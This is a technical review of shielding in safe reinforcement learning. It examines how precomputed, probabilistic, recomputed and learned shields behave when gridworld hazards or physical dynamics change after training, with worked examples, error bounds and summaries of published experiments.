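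The method first trains a policy, called the guide, to move safely in a controlled environment. The guide has no goal there, but it gets a bonus for covering distance because it would otherwise learn to stand still. During training, the researchers disturb its actions by mixing in random noise or the actions of an adversary that tries to cause accidents. A weight α sets the strength of the disturbance. A third variant rewards the guide for varied behaviour. The guide then supervises a new policy, the student, which has to reach a goal in the changed environment. The student acts until it incurs a cost, and then the guide takes over for the rest of the episode.

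The supporting theorem assumes that the two environments have the same actions, that a mapping translates states of the new environment into states of the old one without losing information relevant to safety, and that the possible changes in dynamics are bounded. Under these assumptions, there is a number δ such that a guide that is safe under all dynamics within distance δ of the original is also safe in the new environment, provided the new cost budget is no smaller than the old one. If δ is large, however, there may be no useful policy that meets this condition, and the only safe choice may be a policy that never moves. The link between α and δ is proven only in special cases, so the researchers tested different values of α.

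The guides were run with eight values each for mass and friction, from half to one and a half times the original. The table compares guides trained without noise and with random noise at α = 0.29. Vases are additional obstacles that can move.

| Course | Cost budget | Worst case, no noise | Worst case, with noise | Average, no noise | Average, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 fixed hazard | 5 | 805.1 | 3.2 | 316.7 | 0.1 |
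| 5 hazards, rearranged every epoch | 8 | 862.6 | 95.7 | 268.6 | 18.1 |
| 8 hazards and 8 vases, rearranged every epoch | 25 | 536.9 | 859.0 | 89.3 | 168.2 |

On the first course, the noise turned a dangerous policy into one that stayed within its budget even in the worst case. On the second, it cut costs sharply but not to a safe level, and on the third it raised them. More noise was not always better, and at α = 0.12 the average cost on the first course rose to 438.1. Zubia and colleagues warn that the results come from one batch of guides and don't show which noise level works best.

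The students' results were also mixed. On the second course, with a heavy robot and low friction, a student with a robust guide had almost no excess costs from the start. A different type of student, at the same noise level, reduced excess costs in the first epoch by an average of 87% on that course compared with learning from scratch, but by only 56% under the worst dynamics. On the third course, the worst-case reduction was 16%. Because the guide steps in only after a cost has occurred, it cannot prevent the first contact with a hazard.

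These results apply to changes in dynamics rather than to new hazards. The theorem allows the transition probabilities to vary, but the same states must remain costly. The hazards on the second and third courses move, but they also moved in training, and the robot has sensors that detect them. The training layouts therefore varied, as did the mazes of Zhang and colleagues. The transfer itself changes only mass and friction.

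Noise can nevertheless protect against a new hazard by accident. Suppose that in the lava world, with its original rewards of 50, −50 and −1 per step, a random move replaces the agent's choice with probability 0.1 during training. On row B, the agent makes three moves directly beneath the lava, each with a 2.5% chance of going up into it, so the total risk is 7.3%. Falling in scores nearly 100 points less than reaching the goal, so this risk lowers the average score by about 7 points. The extra steps along row C lower it by only 2 points, and reaching lava from there takes at least two bad moves. The agent would therefore learn to use row C and pass the test. But if someone puts lava in C4 and the agent knows only its own coordinates, the same policy takes it into the lava.

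## What a shield computed on the old layout still guarantees

A shield computed before a change still keeps the agent away from the old hazards, as long as the agent moves the way it used to. It does not protect the agent from a new hazard, and can even force the agent into one.

### Computing a shield

The strictest kind of shield forbids any action that could lead to a violation, however unlikely. To compute it, a program marks the unsafe states, lists where each action can lead, finds the states from which the agent can stay safe forever, and allows only actions that are certain to keep it in those states.

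Finding these states takes several passes over the grid. For example, a corridor has five cells, with lava in cell 5 and ice on cells 3 and 4. On the ice, every action carries the agent one cell to the right. The program first removes cell 5, then cell 4, where every action leads to the lava, and then cell 3, where every action leads to cell 4. Cell 2 stays, because the agent can stop there or turn back. The next pass removes nothing, which leaves cells 1 and 2. The shield therefore blocks a move to the right from cell 2, although cell 3 has no lava.

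Alshiekh and colleagues treat this computation as a game. The environment picks the worst outcome it can, and the agent wins if it never enters an unsafe state. The winning region is the set of states from which the agent can always win. In their example, a car heading for a cliff has to slow down long before it reaches the edge.

Suppose cell 2 freezes after training. The old model no longer covers everything the environment might do, because it lacks the slide from cell 2 to cell 3. The shield therefore allows the agent to move right from cell 1, and the agent slides into the lava. In cell 3 the shield has no safe action to allow. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes this as a fundamental limitation of shielding: when the world diverges from the model, the agent can reach situations that the computation treated as unreachable, where the shield's behaviour is undefined. Allowing the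 least risky actions, as Pranger and Könighofer do, does not help, because every action in cell 3 has a risk of 1.

### Adding probabilities

On a slippery floor, a shield that forbids every possible violation may leave the agent almost nothing to do. A probabilistic shield gives each state a number instead of a yes or no. V(s) is the lowest probability of a violation that the agent can achieve from state s:

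V(s) = 1 if s is unsafe, and otherwise the minimum over all actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

The sum in this equation is the risk of taking action a in state s.

Programs usually compute V by value iteration, which starts with 1 for unsafe states and 0 for all others, then repeatedly applies the equation to every state. After n rounds, V(s) is the lowest probability of a violation within n steps. Suppose the best action in some cell leads to lava with probability 0.1, leads to permanently safe ground with probability 0.4, and leaves the agent where it is with probability 0.5. The rounds give 0.1, 0.15, 0.175, approaching 0.2. If the program stops after three rounds, a shield with a threshold of 0.19 allows the action, although its long-run risk is 0.2. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) therefore builds its shield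 on an upper bound on V, computed with versions of value iteration that produce such bounds.

The shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) looks only ten steps ahead, because the probability of a violation over an unlimited run is often 1. In Pac-Man experiments on a small maze with one ghost, the shield raised the share of games won during training from 4% to 84%. On the largest maze, with four ghosts, agents won no games with or without the shield. Looking ten steps ahead was not enough to keep Pac-Man from being encircled.

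Brorholt and colleagues measured how much the lookahead can affect safety. In one of their environments, the agent chooses between two roads, both 100 steps long. One road is safe. The other gives more reward, but at each step the agent risks slipping into an unsafe state. With a lookahead of 75 steps or fewer, 40.1% of the final policy's episodes were unsafe, the same rate as for an agent without a shield. With a lookahead of 100 steps or more, 0.0% were unsafe.

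### TempestPy and MiniGridSafe

Two tools that Pranger and Könighofer released in 2026 make such shields much easier to build. MiniGridSafe extends MiniGrid with slippery tiles, actions that sometimes repeat, and other moving characters. It automatically translates each grid into a model in PRISM, a language for describing probabilistic systems. TempestPy, a Python library, uses this model to compute the risk of every action in every state. In the sample code, the risk is the probability of a violation within 15 steps, and the threshold is 0.05.

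MiniGridSafe automatically derives the model from the definition of the grid, so the two agree at the start. This removes a common source of error, because designers otherwise have to write the model by hand and may get it wrong. But TempestPy computes the risks once, before training, and stores them. If someone then adds lava to the grid without generating a new model, the stored risks do not change.

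The published tests do not cover a changed layout, because each agent trained on the same grid used to compute its shield. On the grid with lava and slippery tiles, the threshold determined how far the agent had to stay from the lava. In a second test, an adversary patrolled the grid. With the threshold at 0, the shield allowed only actions after which the agent could avoid capture whatever the adversary did. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal, while the adversary kept catching the unshielded agent throughout training. Both results are averages over five runs.

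A worst-case model of this kind covers some changes. If the adversary left its patrol route, the old shield should still work, because its guarantee does not depend on the route. The guarantee would fail if the adversary became faster or a second one appeared.

### New lava beside a slippery path

The following grid had lava only in C3 when the program computed the shield. After training, C2 turns into lava as well.

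| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | | | | |
| **B** | | start | | goal |
| **C** | | new lava | lava | |

The agent can move north, east, south or west. A move succeeds with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. An agent that runs into the outer wall stays in its cell. The threshold is 0.05.

In the old layout, every free cell offers at least one action that can never lead to lava, so V is 0 in all of them. This remains true of the other free cells after the change. In C1, for example, the agent can push west against the wall until it slips up into B1. The risk of an action is therefore simply the probability that it takes the agent straight into lava. For east in B2, the calculation is

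risk(B2, east) = 0.8 × V(B3) + 0.1 × V(A2) + 0.1 × V(C2)

The old model gives a risk of 0 because V(C2) is 0 there, but V(C2) is now 1, so the actual risk is 0.1. North leads to A2, B1 or B3, where V is still 0.

| Action in B2 | Risk in the old model | True risk | Old shield | Recomputed shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| north | 0 | 0 | allows | allows |
| east | 0 | 0.1 | allows | blocks |
| west | 0 | 0.1 | allows | blocks |
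| south | 0 | 0.8 | allows | blocks |

The old shield blocks east in B3 because of the lava in C3, but it allows east in B2, where that move is now just as dangerous.

Suppose the fixed policy goes east from B2, north from B3, east along row A and south to the goal. The old shield never intervenes on this route, so the agent behaves as it would without a shield. It enters the new lava in 11.1% of episodes, 10% on the first move and the rest after it slips back into B2. The recomputed shield allows only north in B2. From there the agent can follow row A to the goal without risk.

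The old shield neither helps nor harms the agent in this case, but it does harm if the new lava appears in A3 instead of C2. Without a shield, an agent in B3 that chooses east reaches the goal with probability 0.8 and slips into lava with probability 0.2 (0.1 each for the old lava in C3 and the new lava in A3). In the old model, east and west each have a risk of 0.1 and south has a risk of 0.8, so the shield blocks all three. It leaves only north, which takes the agent into the new lava with probability 0.8, four times the risk it faced without the shield.

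A shield computed on the old layout can leave the agent worse off than having no shield wherever it forces a detour. The detour leads through cells that were safe in the old layout, but those cells may now contain a new hazard.

### A limit on violations after the change

The examples follow a general rule. Take a fixed policy together with a fixed shield, and run them for h steps. Because neither changes, they act together as a single policy. Let ε be the largest error in the model's transitions for any state and action that this policy uses. For one state and action, the error is half the sum of the absolute differences between the true and the modelled probabilities. If the chance of slipping to each side rises from 0.1 to 0.2, for instance, the chance of success falls from 0.8 to 0.6, and the error is ½ × (0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.2. Then:

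P(violation within h steps) ≤ M(old hazards) + M(new hazards) + h × ε

M stands for the probability, calculated with the old model's transitions, that the policy enters the cells in question within h steps.

This holds because we can compare two copies of the agent that start in the same state, one moving according to the old model and the other according to the real environment. While they are in the same state, we can match their random moves so that they separate with a probability of at most ε per step. The probability that they separate within h steps is then at most h × ε. If they never separate, the real agent enters a hazard only when its modelled copy enters the same cell, which is either an old hazard or a new one. The limit is the sum of the probabilities that the copies separate, that the modelled copy enters an old hazard, and that it enters a new one.

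For the grid with new lava in C2, M(old hazards) is 0 and M(new hazards) is 0.111. The transitions have not changed, so ε is 0 and the limit equals the true probability of 11.1%. If the floor has also changed, with an error of 0.01 per step, 15 steps add 0.15 and the limit rises to about 26%. The 0.15 slightly overstates the probability that the two copies separate, which is 1 − 0.99^15, or about 0.14.

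The old shield is designed to control only M(old hazards). Its calculation treats the new hazards as ordinary cells, so M(new hazards) depends on where the policy goes and where the shield diverts it. A stricter threshold does not help; lowering it from 0.05 to 0.001 changes nothing in B2, because the old model assigns east a risk of exactly 0.

The limit also shows a problem with long lookaheads. The two roads of Brorholt and colleagues required a lookahead of 100 steps. With an error of 0.01 per step, h × ε is then 1, and the limit rules out nothing. Jansen and colleagues look only a few steps ahead partly because such errors accumulate. A shorter lookahead makes the claim more reliable, but the claim then covers fewer steps, and the agent still has to survive the rest.

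The limit holds only if ε is the worst error the policy can encounter, not the average. Brorholt and colleagues track how their learned model improves by averaging its error over states and actions. A grid with 400 states and four actions has 1,600 state-action pairs, so a model with an average error of 0.01 could be completely wrong about 16 of them. If those 16 are next to the lava, the low average does not show that the agent is safe.

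In other cases the limit is far too pessimistic. When the chance of slipping to each side doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, h × ε reaches 1 after five steps. Yet a shield with a threshold of 0 would still be sound, because it depends only on which cells each action can reach, and a higher chance of slipping adds no new ones. In B3 of the old layout, this shield allows only north, which cannot end in C3 however slippery the floor is. A shield with a threshold of 0.1 would also allow east there, and the true risk of that move would double to 0.2.

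### What the formal guarantees assume

Recent work has strengthened shields' guarantees, mainly by limiting the risk of a whole run instead of each action, but the new guarantees still depend on the model.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues give the agent a budget for the total probability of a violation. Each state has a safety level, the part of the budget still available there. When the agent acts, it assigns a level to every possible next state. The probability-weighted average of these levels must not exceed the current level, and each state's level must be at least the upper bound on its V.

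On the slippery three-by-four grid described earlier, a threshold of 0.1 per action allowed two risky moves in a row. With a total budget of 0.1, the first move uses all of it. The lava has a level of 1 and the agent arrives in the next cell with a level of 0, since 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1. The shield then blocks the second risky move.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every memoryless policy learned inside this shield stays within the total budget in both training and testing. In their experiments, which included grids of up to 20 by 20 cells and a version of Pac-Man with more than 100,000 states, the shielded agents kept to budgets of 1% or 5%. The proof requires the designer to know the safety dynamics, meaning which states are unsafe and every transition that affects the chance of reaching them. The researchers call this assumption strong and note that most shielding methods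 make it.

With the new lava in C2, the budget calculation is still consistent, but its result is wrong. Suppose the agent in B2 has a budget of 0. In the old model V(C2) is 0, so the agent may move east and assign a level of 0 to each of the three cells it could reach. By the proof, no violation should then occur, but the real agent has a 10% chance of slipping into lava on that move.

Ideally, a shield would keep every policy within the overall limit and never interfere with a policy that already respects it. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that, even with a perfect model, no shield can do both in every environment if the limit lies strictly between 0 and 1.

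The proof uses a small example. A coin toss sends the agent to one of two rooms, each with a safe door and a deadly door, and the limit on the probability of death is 0.5. A policy that takes the deadly door in only one room respects the limit, but a policy that takes it in both does not. If the agent chooses the deadly door in the first room, the shield should allow it only if the policy would have chosen the safe door in the other room, which cannot be determined from a single run. Blocking the door may therefore interfere with a safe policy, but if the shield allows the deadly door in both rooms, an agent that always chooses it is certain to die.

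Heck and colleagues also tested a common type of shield that allows any action whose risk is at most a fixed amount above the lowest available risk. In a power-management task with a limit of 1%, the unshielded agent had a violation probability of 47.9%, and the shield didn't reduce it because it allowed every action. On a drone-delivery grid with the same limit, the shield reduced the violation probability of an agent acting at random from 96.2% to 5.2%, still above the limit. A new shield that Heck and colleagues built from records of earlier runs stayed within the limit in both cases, although it blocked more actions on the drone grid to do so. The new shield's guarantee assumes full knowledge of the Markov decision process, so an unmodelled hazard would invalidate it too.

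*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) defines such conditions formally. An environment is compatible with a shield if it meets the assumptions of the shield's specification, including a correct model of the possible transitions. The specification may leave some quantities unknown, so the environment can vary somewhat and remain compatible. The safety guarantee does not apply in an incompatible environment.

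### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have frozen a computed shield, added a hazard, and counted violations with and without the shield. The calculations above prove that an outdated shield can be useless or harmful, but they don't show how often either happens in practice.

The closest experiment, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019), trained a policy for the cart-pole task, in which a moving cart has to keep a pole upright, and then tested it on longer runs. Without a shield, the probability of a safe run dropped to almost zero, but with one it stayed at 100%, estimated from 100 runs. The shield still worked because the longer runs didn't change how the cart moved or which states were unsafe, so its model was still correct.

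Other researchers avoid the problem by updating the shield. Jin and colleagues add obstacles after training, but their shield receives the new layout. *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* (2020) acknowledges that an initially accurate model can become wrong as the environment changes. Its method recomputes the shield at regular intervals during operation.

MiniGridSafe would make the missing experiment fairly simple. A researcher could generate a shield from one grid, add lava without generating a new model, and run the comparison of shielded and unshielded agents described earlier. Some of the new lava should lie on the detours that the old shield enforces, because a test with lava only on the policy's usual route would miss the cases in which the shield itself causes the violation.

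## Shields that are given the new layout

A shield given the locations of the new hazards can keep the agent out of them. The agent may still fail at its task because its policy still steers it along the old route. Someone also has to supply the new layout, and the shield has to process it before the agent reaches the changed cells.

### Safe but stuck

Jin and colleagues ran the most direct test. They trained an agent on a seven-by-seven grid with an open middle, then put obstacles in four neighbouring cells across its shortest path. The agent learned with Dyna-Q, a version of Q-learning that also stores the agent's transitions. After each real step, it replays ten stored transitions and updates the Q-table as if they had just happened. The stored transitions form a model of the grid, and half of the agent's training moves were exploratory so that this model would be reasonably complete.

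In the test, only the shield had the new layout. The unshielded agent followed its old path into an obstacle. The agent with a post-shield that replaces every unsafe move with "stop" halted in front of the obstacle and never reached the goal.

Shields that interfere as little as possible are prone to this problem because they let the agent move right up to the obstacle before they intervene. More cautious shields can cause it too. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) tests two shields on grids shared by several agents with limited views. One shield often makes every agent stay where it is. When the agents chose at random among the permitted actions, both shields eliminated collisions in all configurations, but a shield can do that by keeping every agent still. Where obstacles were dense and the agents could not see far, the shields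 sometimes found no safe combination of actions. This became much rarer as the agents' range of vision grew.

### Replanning around the obstacle

Jin and colleagues propose a shield that looks ahead and replans locally. The user picks a prediction horizon N. At each time step, the procedure is as follows:

1. The shield checks whether the next N + 1 moves of the fixed policy are safe in the new layout. If they are, the agent makes its usual move.
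2. If not, the shield copies the Q-values of all cells within N + 1 moves into a temporary table.
3. It then practises in simulation. It repeatedly picks a cell within N moves and an action, replaces the action if it is unsafe, looks up the result in the stored model and updates the temporary table with the usual Q-learning formula.
4. The agent takes the best action in the temporary table, or occasionally a random one. The shield checks this action too and replaces it if necessary.

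At the next time step, the procedure starts again from the original Q-table.

The upper test layout of the lava world shows why the horizon matters. The agent is again in B2, about to move right, into the lava. The old Q-table rates A2, B1 and C2 each as seven moves from the goal.

With N = 0, the shield updates only the values for B2, so the three neighbours remain tied, and the agent can go back and forth between B2 and A2 or B1 indefinitely.

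With N = 1, the shield also updates the neighbours. Once the temporary table has settled, A2 and B1 are nine moves from the goal, because the shortest path from either no longer goes through B3. C2 is still seven moves away, so the agent moves down. In C2, the old table rates up and right equally. If the policy chooses up, the shield finds that the following move would end in lava and replans until right is rated higher. The agent continues along row C and, if it makes no random moves, reaches the goal after ten moves in total.

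Looking further ahead helps because it leaves less outdated information in the temporary table. The table converges to the best values the agent can achieve with the shield in place if the stored model is complete, the horizon covers every reachable cell, the layout no longer changes and the learning settings are suitable. This convergence is not guaranteed with short horizons, and the random moves are meant to get the agent out of loops eventually.

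Jin and colleagues discard the temporary table because what the agent learns near a hazard may soon be wrong. If the agent permanently learned to avoid a shut gate, it would keep avoiding the gate after it opened.

### Results with obstacles and a gate

In a second test, on a six-by-six grid, the agent trained with an open gate on its shortest route. In the test environment, the gate stayed shut until the third time step. The table shows the results of both tests. Path lengths are multiples of the shortest possible path, averaged over six starting cells, and ∞ means the agent did not reach the goal.

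| Agent | Path length, obstacles | Path length, gate | Seconds per step, obstacles | Seconds per step, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unshielded | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| Retrained in the test environment, unshielded | 1.000 | 1.354 | 0.718 | 0.729 |
| Shield that stops the agent | ∞ | 1.000 | ∞ | 0.747 |
| Predictive shield, N = 0 | ∞ | 1.073 | ∞ | 0.862 |
| Predictive shield, N = 1 | 1.062 | 1.058 | 1.150 | 0.936 |
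| Predictive shield, N = 2 | 1.046 | 1.050 | 1.764 | 0.965 |

The table doesn't separate collisions from time-outs. In the obstacle test, the unshielded agent crashed, the one with the stopping shield stood still, and the one with N = 0 was still circling after 30 time steps, yet all three have the same score.

With N = 1, the agent's path around the obstacles was on average only 6.2% longer than the shortest one. Jin and colleagues attribute the extra length to the random moves. The retrained agent found the shortest path, but only after training in the new layout. Because replanning takes time, a step in the obstacle test took 60% longer with N = 1 than for the retrained agent, and about two and a half times as long with N = 2.

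The simplest shield did best in the gate test. It stopped the agent in front of the gate, which opened shortly afterwards, and the agent walked through. With the predictive shield, the agent started a detour and turned back when the gate opened. In the run Jin and colleagues describe in detail, this agent still arrived four steps before the retrained agent, which took 13 steps to walk around. The retrained agent may have missed the shorter route because a Q-table with one entry per cell and action can't represent a gate that is shut at one time and open at another.

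Jin and colleagues consider the stopping shield's success a coincidence of the gate's position and opening time, and caution against generalising from it. If the gate stayed shut until the seventh time step or later, the agent should take the detour, but the stopping shield would keep it waiting. The predictive shield can't distinguish these cases in advance either, because it plans as if the gate's current state will not change.

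### What the test does not cover

The experiment measures whether the agent still reaches its goal, not whether the new shield prevents violations. Jin and colleagues prove that an agent that starts in a state with a safe action available never breaks the safety rule. Their one-sentence proof is that the shield checks every action just before the agent carries it out. The proof assumes that someone has supplied a safety controller, a component that identifies which actions are safe in every state and at every time step of the new environment. The absence of collisions in the experiment follows from this assumption, and the paper does not explain how to build the controller.

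If the new map omitted an obstacle, replanning would not restore the guarantee, because the simulated practice relies on the same map and could produce a detour through that obstacle. The experiment does not include an incomplete map.

It also covers only two small grids, with no slippery floors or freely moving obstacles. An obstacle that can move one cell per step could be in any of 25 cells after three steps, more than half of either grid. A shield that had to keep the agent out of all 25 would leave it very little room. Jin and colleagues expect that a finer grid or a continuous space could make the method too slow.

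### How quickly the shield needs the new layout

Even with a perfect map of the new layout, a new shield can protect the agent only if it takes over while the agent can still stay safe. In the icy corridor described earlier, cells 3 and 4 carry the agent towards cell 5. If lava appears in cell 5 when the agent is already in cell 3, no shield can keep the agent out of it. The time available for the switch depends on how close the agent is to the change and whether it can stop.

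On a small grid, the tools of Pranger and Könighofer make it easy to recompute a shield after a change. Someone has to enter the change unless the shield can detect it. The shield in *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this by detecting violated assumptions while the agent runs. The methods below differ in when they compute the new shield and what the agent does in the meantime.

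### Computing risks on the way to a decision

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* does the computation in parts during the run. In its two-player version of Snake, a snake can change direction only at crossings. When the agent's snake enters a corridor, the program works out where both snakes could be when it reaches the next crossing, and what could happen for a fixed number of steps after that. It then computes the risk of a collision for each exit from the crossing, using only this small part of the model. If the opponent commits to a corridor in the meantime, the program can recalculate with less uncertainty.

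The researchers measured 200 computations for each setting. With a lookahead of up to 17 steps, every computation took less than a second. With 20 steps, the average was still below a second, but the slowest took about three seconds. The time grew exponentially with the lookahead, and at nearly 30 steps the average exceeded ten seconds. For comparison, Jansen and colleagues needed about six hours to compute a complete shield in advance for a similar setting, with a lookahead of only ten steps.

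The shield can use a relative threshold, which compares each exit with the safest one. An exit stays open if

δ × (its risk) ≤ (lowest risk of any exit)

for a number δ between 0 and 1 that the user picks. With δ = 0.5, the shield allows up to twice the lowest risk. If the safest exit has a risk of 0.02, the limit is 0.04, but if it has a risk of 0.4, the limit is 0.8. This rule always leaves at least one exit open, at the price of allowing very risky ones when all exits are dangerous. With δ = 1, only the safest exits remain.

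A simple Q-learning agent trained with a 15-step shield lost no training games to collisions. It won 96 of 100 games after training, while an agent trained without a shield won 54.

The designer supplies the map and the probabilities of the opponent's choices, and the program observes the snakes' current positions. If someone added a wall to the program's map, the program would account for it in its next computation. The researchers consider the method suitable for changing environments, but their agents played on the same maps they had trained on, so only the positions of the snakes and apples changed.

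If the agent reaches a crossing before the computation finishes, it has to wait. The computation time has no upper limit, so the researchers recommend the method only where waiting is possible. The agent also makes no decisions inside a corridor, so if a hazard appeared ahead of it there, the shield would have no decision to block.

### A new shield around an old network

In *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019) compute a complete new shield for the changed environment and leave the trained network unchanged. They work with physical systems, such as a pendulum that has to stay upright, whose positions and speeds vary continuously, so a program can't list all the states.

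The method first searches for a simple program that imitates the network. For the pendulum, it found one that computes the control action from the angle η and the angular velocity ω:

action = −12.05η − 5.87ω

A solver then looks for a region of states that contains every possible starting state and no unsafe state, and that the simple program never leaves. During operation, the shield predicts the state that the network's next action would lead to. If that state is inside the region, the shield allows the action. Otherwise, the simple program chooses the action for that step. The shield uses the network whenever it can because the network is usually the better controller.

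When the environment changes, an engineer enters the new equations of motion or safety limits, and the method searches for a new program and region. In one test, Zhu and colleagues tightened the pendulum's limit from 90 to 30 degrees and restricted its angular velocity similarly. The old region was no longer safe because it included states beyond the new limits. Without a new shield, the network broke the new limits 41 times in 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps. The new shield prevented all these violations and overrode only 414 of the five million decisions.

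They then tested larger networks on four other changes, again with 1,000 runs each:

| Change | Failures without a shield | Time to compute the new shield | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole: pole 0.15 m longer | 3 | 239 s | 8 |
| Pendulum: 0.3 kg heavier | 77 | 581 s | 8,748 |
| Pendulum: 0.15 m longer | 76 | 483 s | 7,060 |
| Self-driving car: new obstacle | 203 | 392 s | 108,320 |

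According to Zhu and colleagues, the new shields prevented these failures. Computing the shields took four to ten minutes, while training one of these networks took at least 25 minutes.

Adding an obstacle to the car's environment is the closest case to adding lava to a grid. The shield intervened in about 2% of the car's steps, or more than 500 times for every failure the car had without a shield. In another test, with eight cars driving in a convoy, the network often chose another unsafe action right after the shield corrected it, so one dangerous situation led to a series of interventions. Something similar may have happened with the obstacle. The results for the changed environments don't include how long the car took or whether it completed its drive, so it may have been safe but stuck.

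The method does not protect the system while the new shield is being computed. The tests began with that shield already in place, which in practice would mean keeping the system out of the changed environment for several minutes. Computing the shield for the car took 392 seconds. A grid robot could stop and wait that long, but a pendulum would fall over. With some settings for the shape of the region, the solver also failed to find a region within two hours, even for the pendulum.

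### Adding walls and targets during a run

*Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) lets a user change the task while a robot moves through a grid. The user can place walls, which the robot must not hit, or mark tiles that it has to keep visiting. The program then recomputes the shield without changing the policy. This requires information about which moves are possible, but not about their probabilities or rewards.

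The marked tiles address agents that are safe but stuck. An ordinary shield enforces only safety, meaning that nothing bad happens, so a robot that never moves satisfies it. The shield of Anand and colleagues also enforces liveness, meaning that something good eventually happens.

The shield changes the probabilities with which the policy chooses its actions. Unsafe actions get a probability of 0. Actions that lead towards a marked tile get a bonus of γ × n, where n is the number of times the robot could have taken such an action since it last took one. The shield then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1, removes any that are no greater than a small threshold θ, and rescales again.

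Suppose in some cell the policy goes right with probability 0.9 and down, towards a marked tile, with probability 0.1. With γ = 0.1, the probability of going down rises to 1.1 / 2 = 0.55 after the robot has missed ten chances. After n missed chances, the probability of going right is 0.9 / (1 + 0.1n). With θ = 0.05, the shield removes "right" once this probability falls to 0.05, which happens at n = 170. From then on, the robot has to go down. With γ = 1, this happens after 17 missed chances. A higher γ therefore gets the robot to its target sooner but interferes more with the policy. The user can adjust γ during the run.

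The calculation requires a policy that gives every action some probability. If a greedy policy always picked one unsafe action, the shield would set that action's probability to 0 and leave no action to choose. Anand and colleagues suggest first adding a small probability to every action.

The evaluation used 383 random grids with sides of 5 to 13 cells. On each grid, a robot that had already learned to collect rewards also had to keep visiting a marked region. Each run lasted 100,000 steps. The shield was compared with a simpler method that only makes the policy more random. For a similar loss of reward, the shielded robot visited the region much more often because it headed there directly instead of finding it by chance. Frequent visits reduced the reward more when the region was far from where the robot earned its rewards.

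The robot can keep moving during an update, but the guarantee holds only if it can still meet all the old and new requirements from every state it occupies until the update finishes. New targets rarely cause problems on a grid where the robot can always turn round, but a new wall or hazard may leave it in a cell from which it cannot avoid a violation. The updates in the evaluation added only targets, so the results do not show how well the method handles hazards that appear in front of a moving robot.

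## Learned shields on layouts they have not seen

Without a map of the new layout, a shield can still protect the agent if it detects danger in what the agent observes. A learned shield does this using records of earlier accidents. OATML (2019), an Oxford machine-learning group that ran an early test of the idea, gives the example of a hot oven, which is dangerous to touch even in a room we have never entered. A learned shield may cope with a known hazard in a new place but fail on a new kind of hazard, just as someone who has learned about hot ovens may still slip on a wet floor. Researchers have mostly tested known hazards in new places.

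### From accident records to a shield

Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a Few Environments in Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, call their learned shield a blocker. They built and used it as follows:

1. While the agent trains, the program stores every pair of state and action, with a label for whether a catastrophe occurred.
2. After training, a separate neural network learns to predict the label. For each stored pair, its error is −ln(p) if a catastrophe occurred and −ln(1 − p) if not, where p is the predicted probability of a catastrophe. A prediction of 0.1 for a fatal action costs 2.3, and a prediction of 0.9 costs only 0.1.
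3. During the test, the blocker checks the action with the highest Q-value. If p exceeds a threshold, such as 0.5, it rejects the action and checks the one with the next-highest Q-value.
4. If the blocker rejects every action, the episode ends.

Suppose moving left has the highest Q-value, 0.8, but the blocker predicts a 0.96 probability that it leads to a catastrophe. The blocker rejects left and checks up, which has a Q-value of 0.7. If the predicted probability of catastrophe for up is 0.1, the agent moves up.

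The blocker predicts only whether the action itself ends in a catastrophe, which is narrower than the risk that a computed shield uses. The prediction also comes without a guarantee. The agent must have accidents before the blocker can learn, so Kenton and colleagues assume a simulator in which accidents do no harm.

### Lava on unseen grids

The test used five-by-five grids with walls, one goal and one lava cell. Reaching the goal earned 1, entering the lava earned −1, and an episode that lasted 50 steps ended with 0. Only the layout varied. The agents trained on sets of 1 to 1,000 grids and then had to solve unseen grids from the same distribution without further learning.

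The agent saw the whole grid in the Full version, while in Reveal it uncovered the map as it moved, with a view of three by three cells. All the agents used DQN, a form of Q-learning that replaces the table with a neural network, and trained for a million episodes. Kenton and colleagues compared plain DQN, DQN with a blocker, an ensemble that averaged the Q-values of nine separately trained networks, and an ensemble with a blocker. They ran each method with nine random seeds.

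Plain DQN performed almost perfectly on its training grids but still entered the lava on some unseen grids, even after training on 1,000. This is consistent with policies overfitting to their training layouts. The blocker, the ensemble and the combination of the two lowered the catastrophe rate, but not to zero. Kenton and colleagues published the results as charts of averages. For Reveal, the chart scales are marked from 0 to 9% of test grids for catastrophes and from 25% to 75% for solved grids. The ensemble is not a shield, but it helped because averaging reduces the influence of a single network's mistake. In one example from the Full version, one of the nine networks would have moved left into the lava, but averaging all nine led to a safe move. The blocker would also have rejected the move left.

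Agents solved more test grids in Full than in Reveal, but their catastrophe rates were similar, probably because a three-by-three view already includes every cell the agent can enter next. A larger view helps the agent find the goal but does little to help it judge whether the next step is safe.

The percentages are low partly because of how the grids are designed. Each grid has one lava cell among 25, so an agent that can't recognise lava will often avoid it by luck. The same agent would probably do worse in the lava world, where lava covers several cells next to the shortest route.

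### The price of false alarms

With more than 100 training grids, DQN with a blocker solved fewer Reveal test grids than plain DQN. Kenton and colleagues suspect the blocker was too cautious and rejected safe moves the agent needed. OATML's summary of the study is more general and more favourable, describing the changes as reducing catastrophes without lowering the share of solved grids.

A small error rate per move can add up to a much larger one over a whole route. Suppose a blocker wrongly rejects each safe move with 2% probability, independently, and the route to the goal takes six moves. The probability of at least one false alarm on the route is 1 − 0.98^6, or about 11%. If plain DQN enters the lava on 6% of grids and the blocker prevents two thirds of these accidents, the blocker saves the agent on 4% of grids but interrupts a safe route on about 11%.

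An agent may still find another way to the goal after an interruption. However, an agent with a fixed policy can also remain safe but get stuck, as in the lava world with an updated shield.

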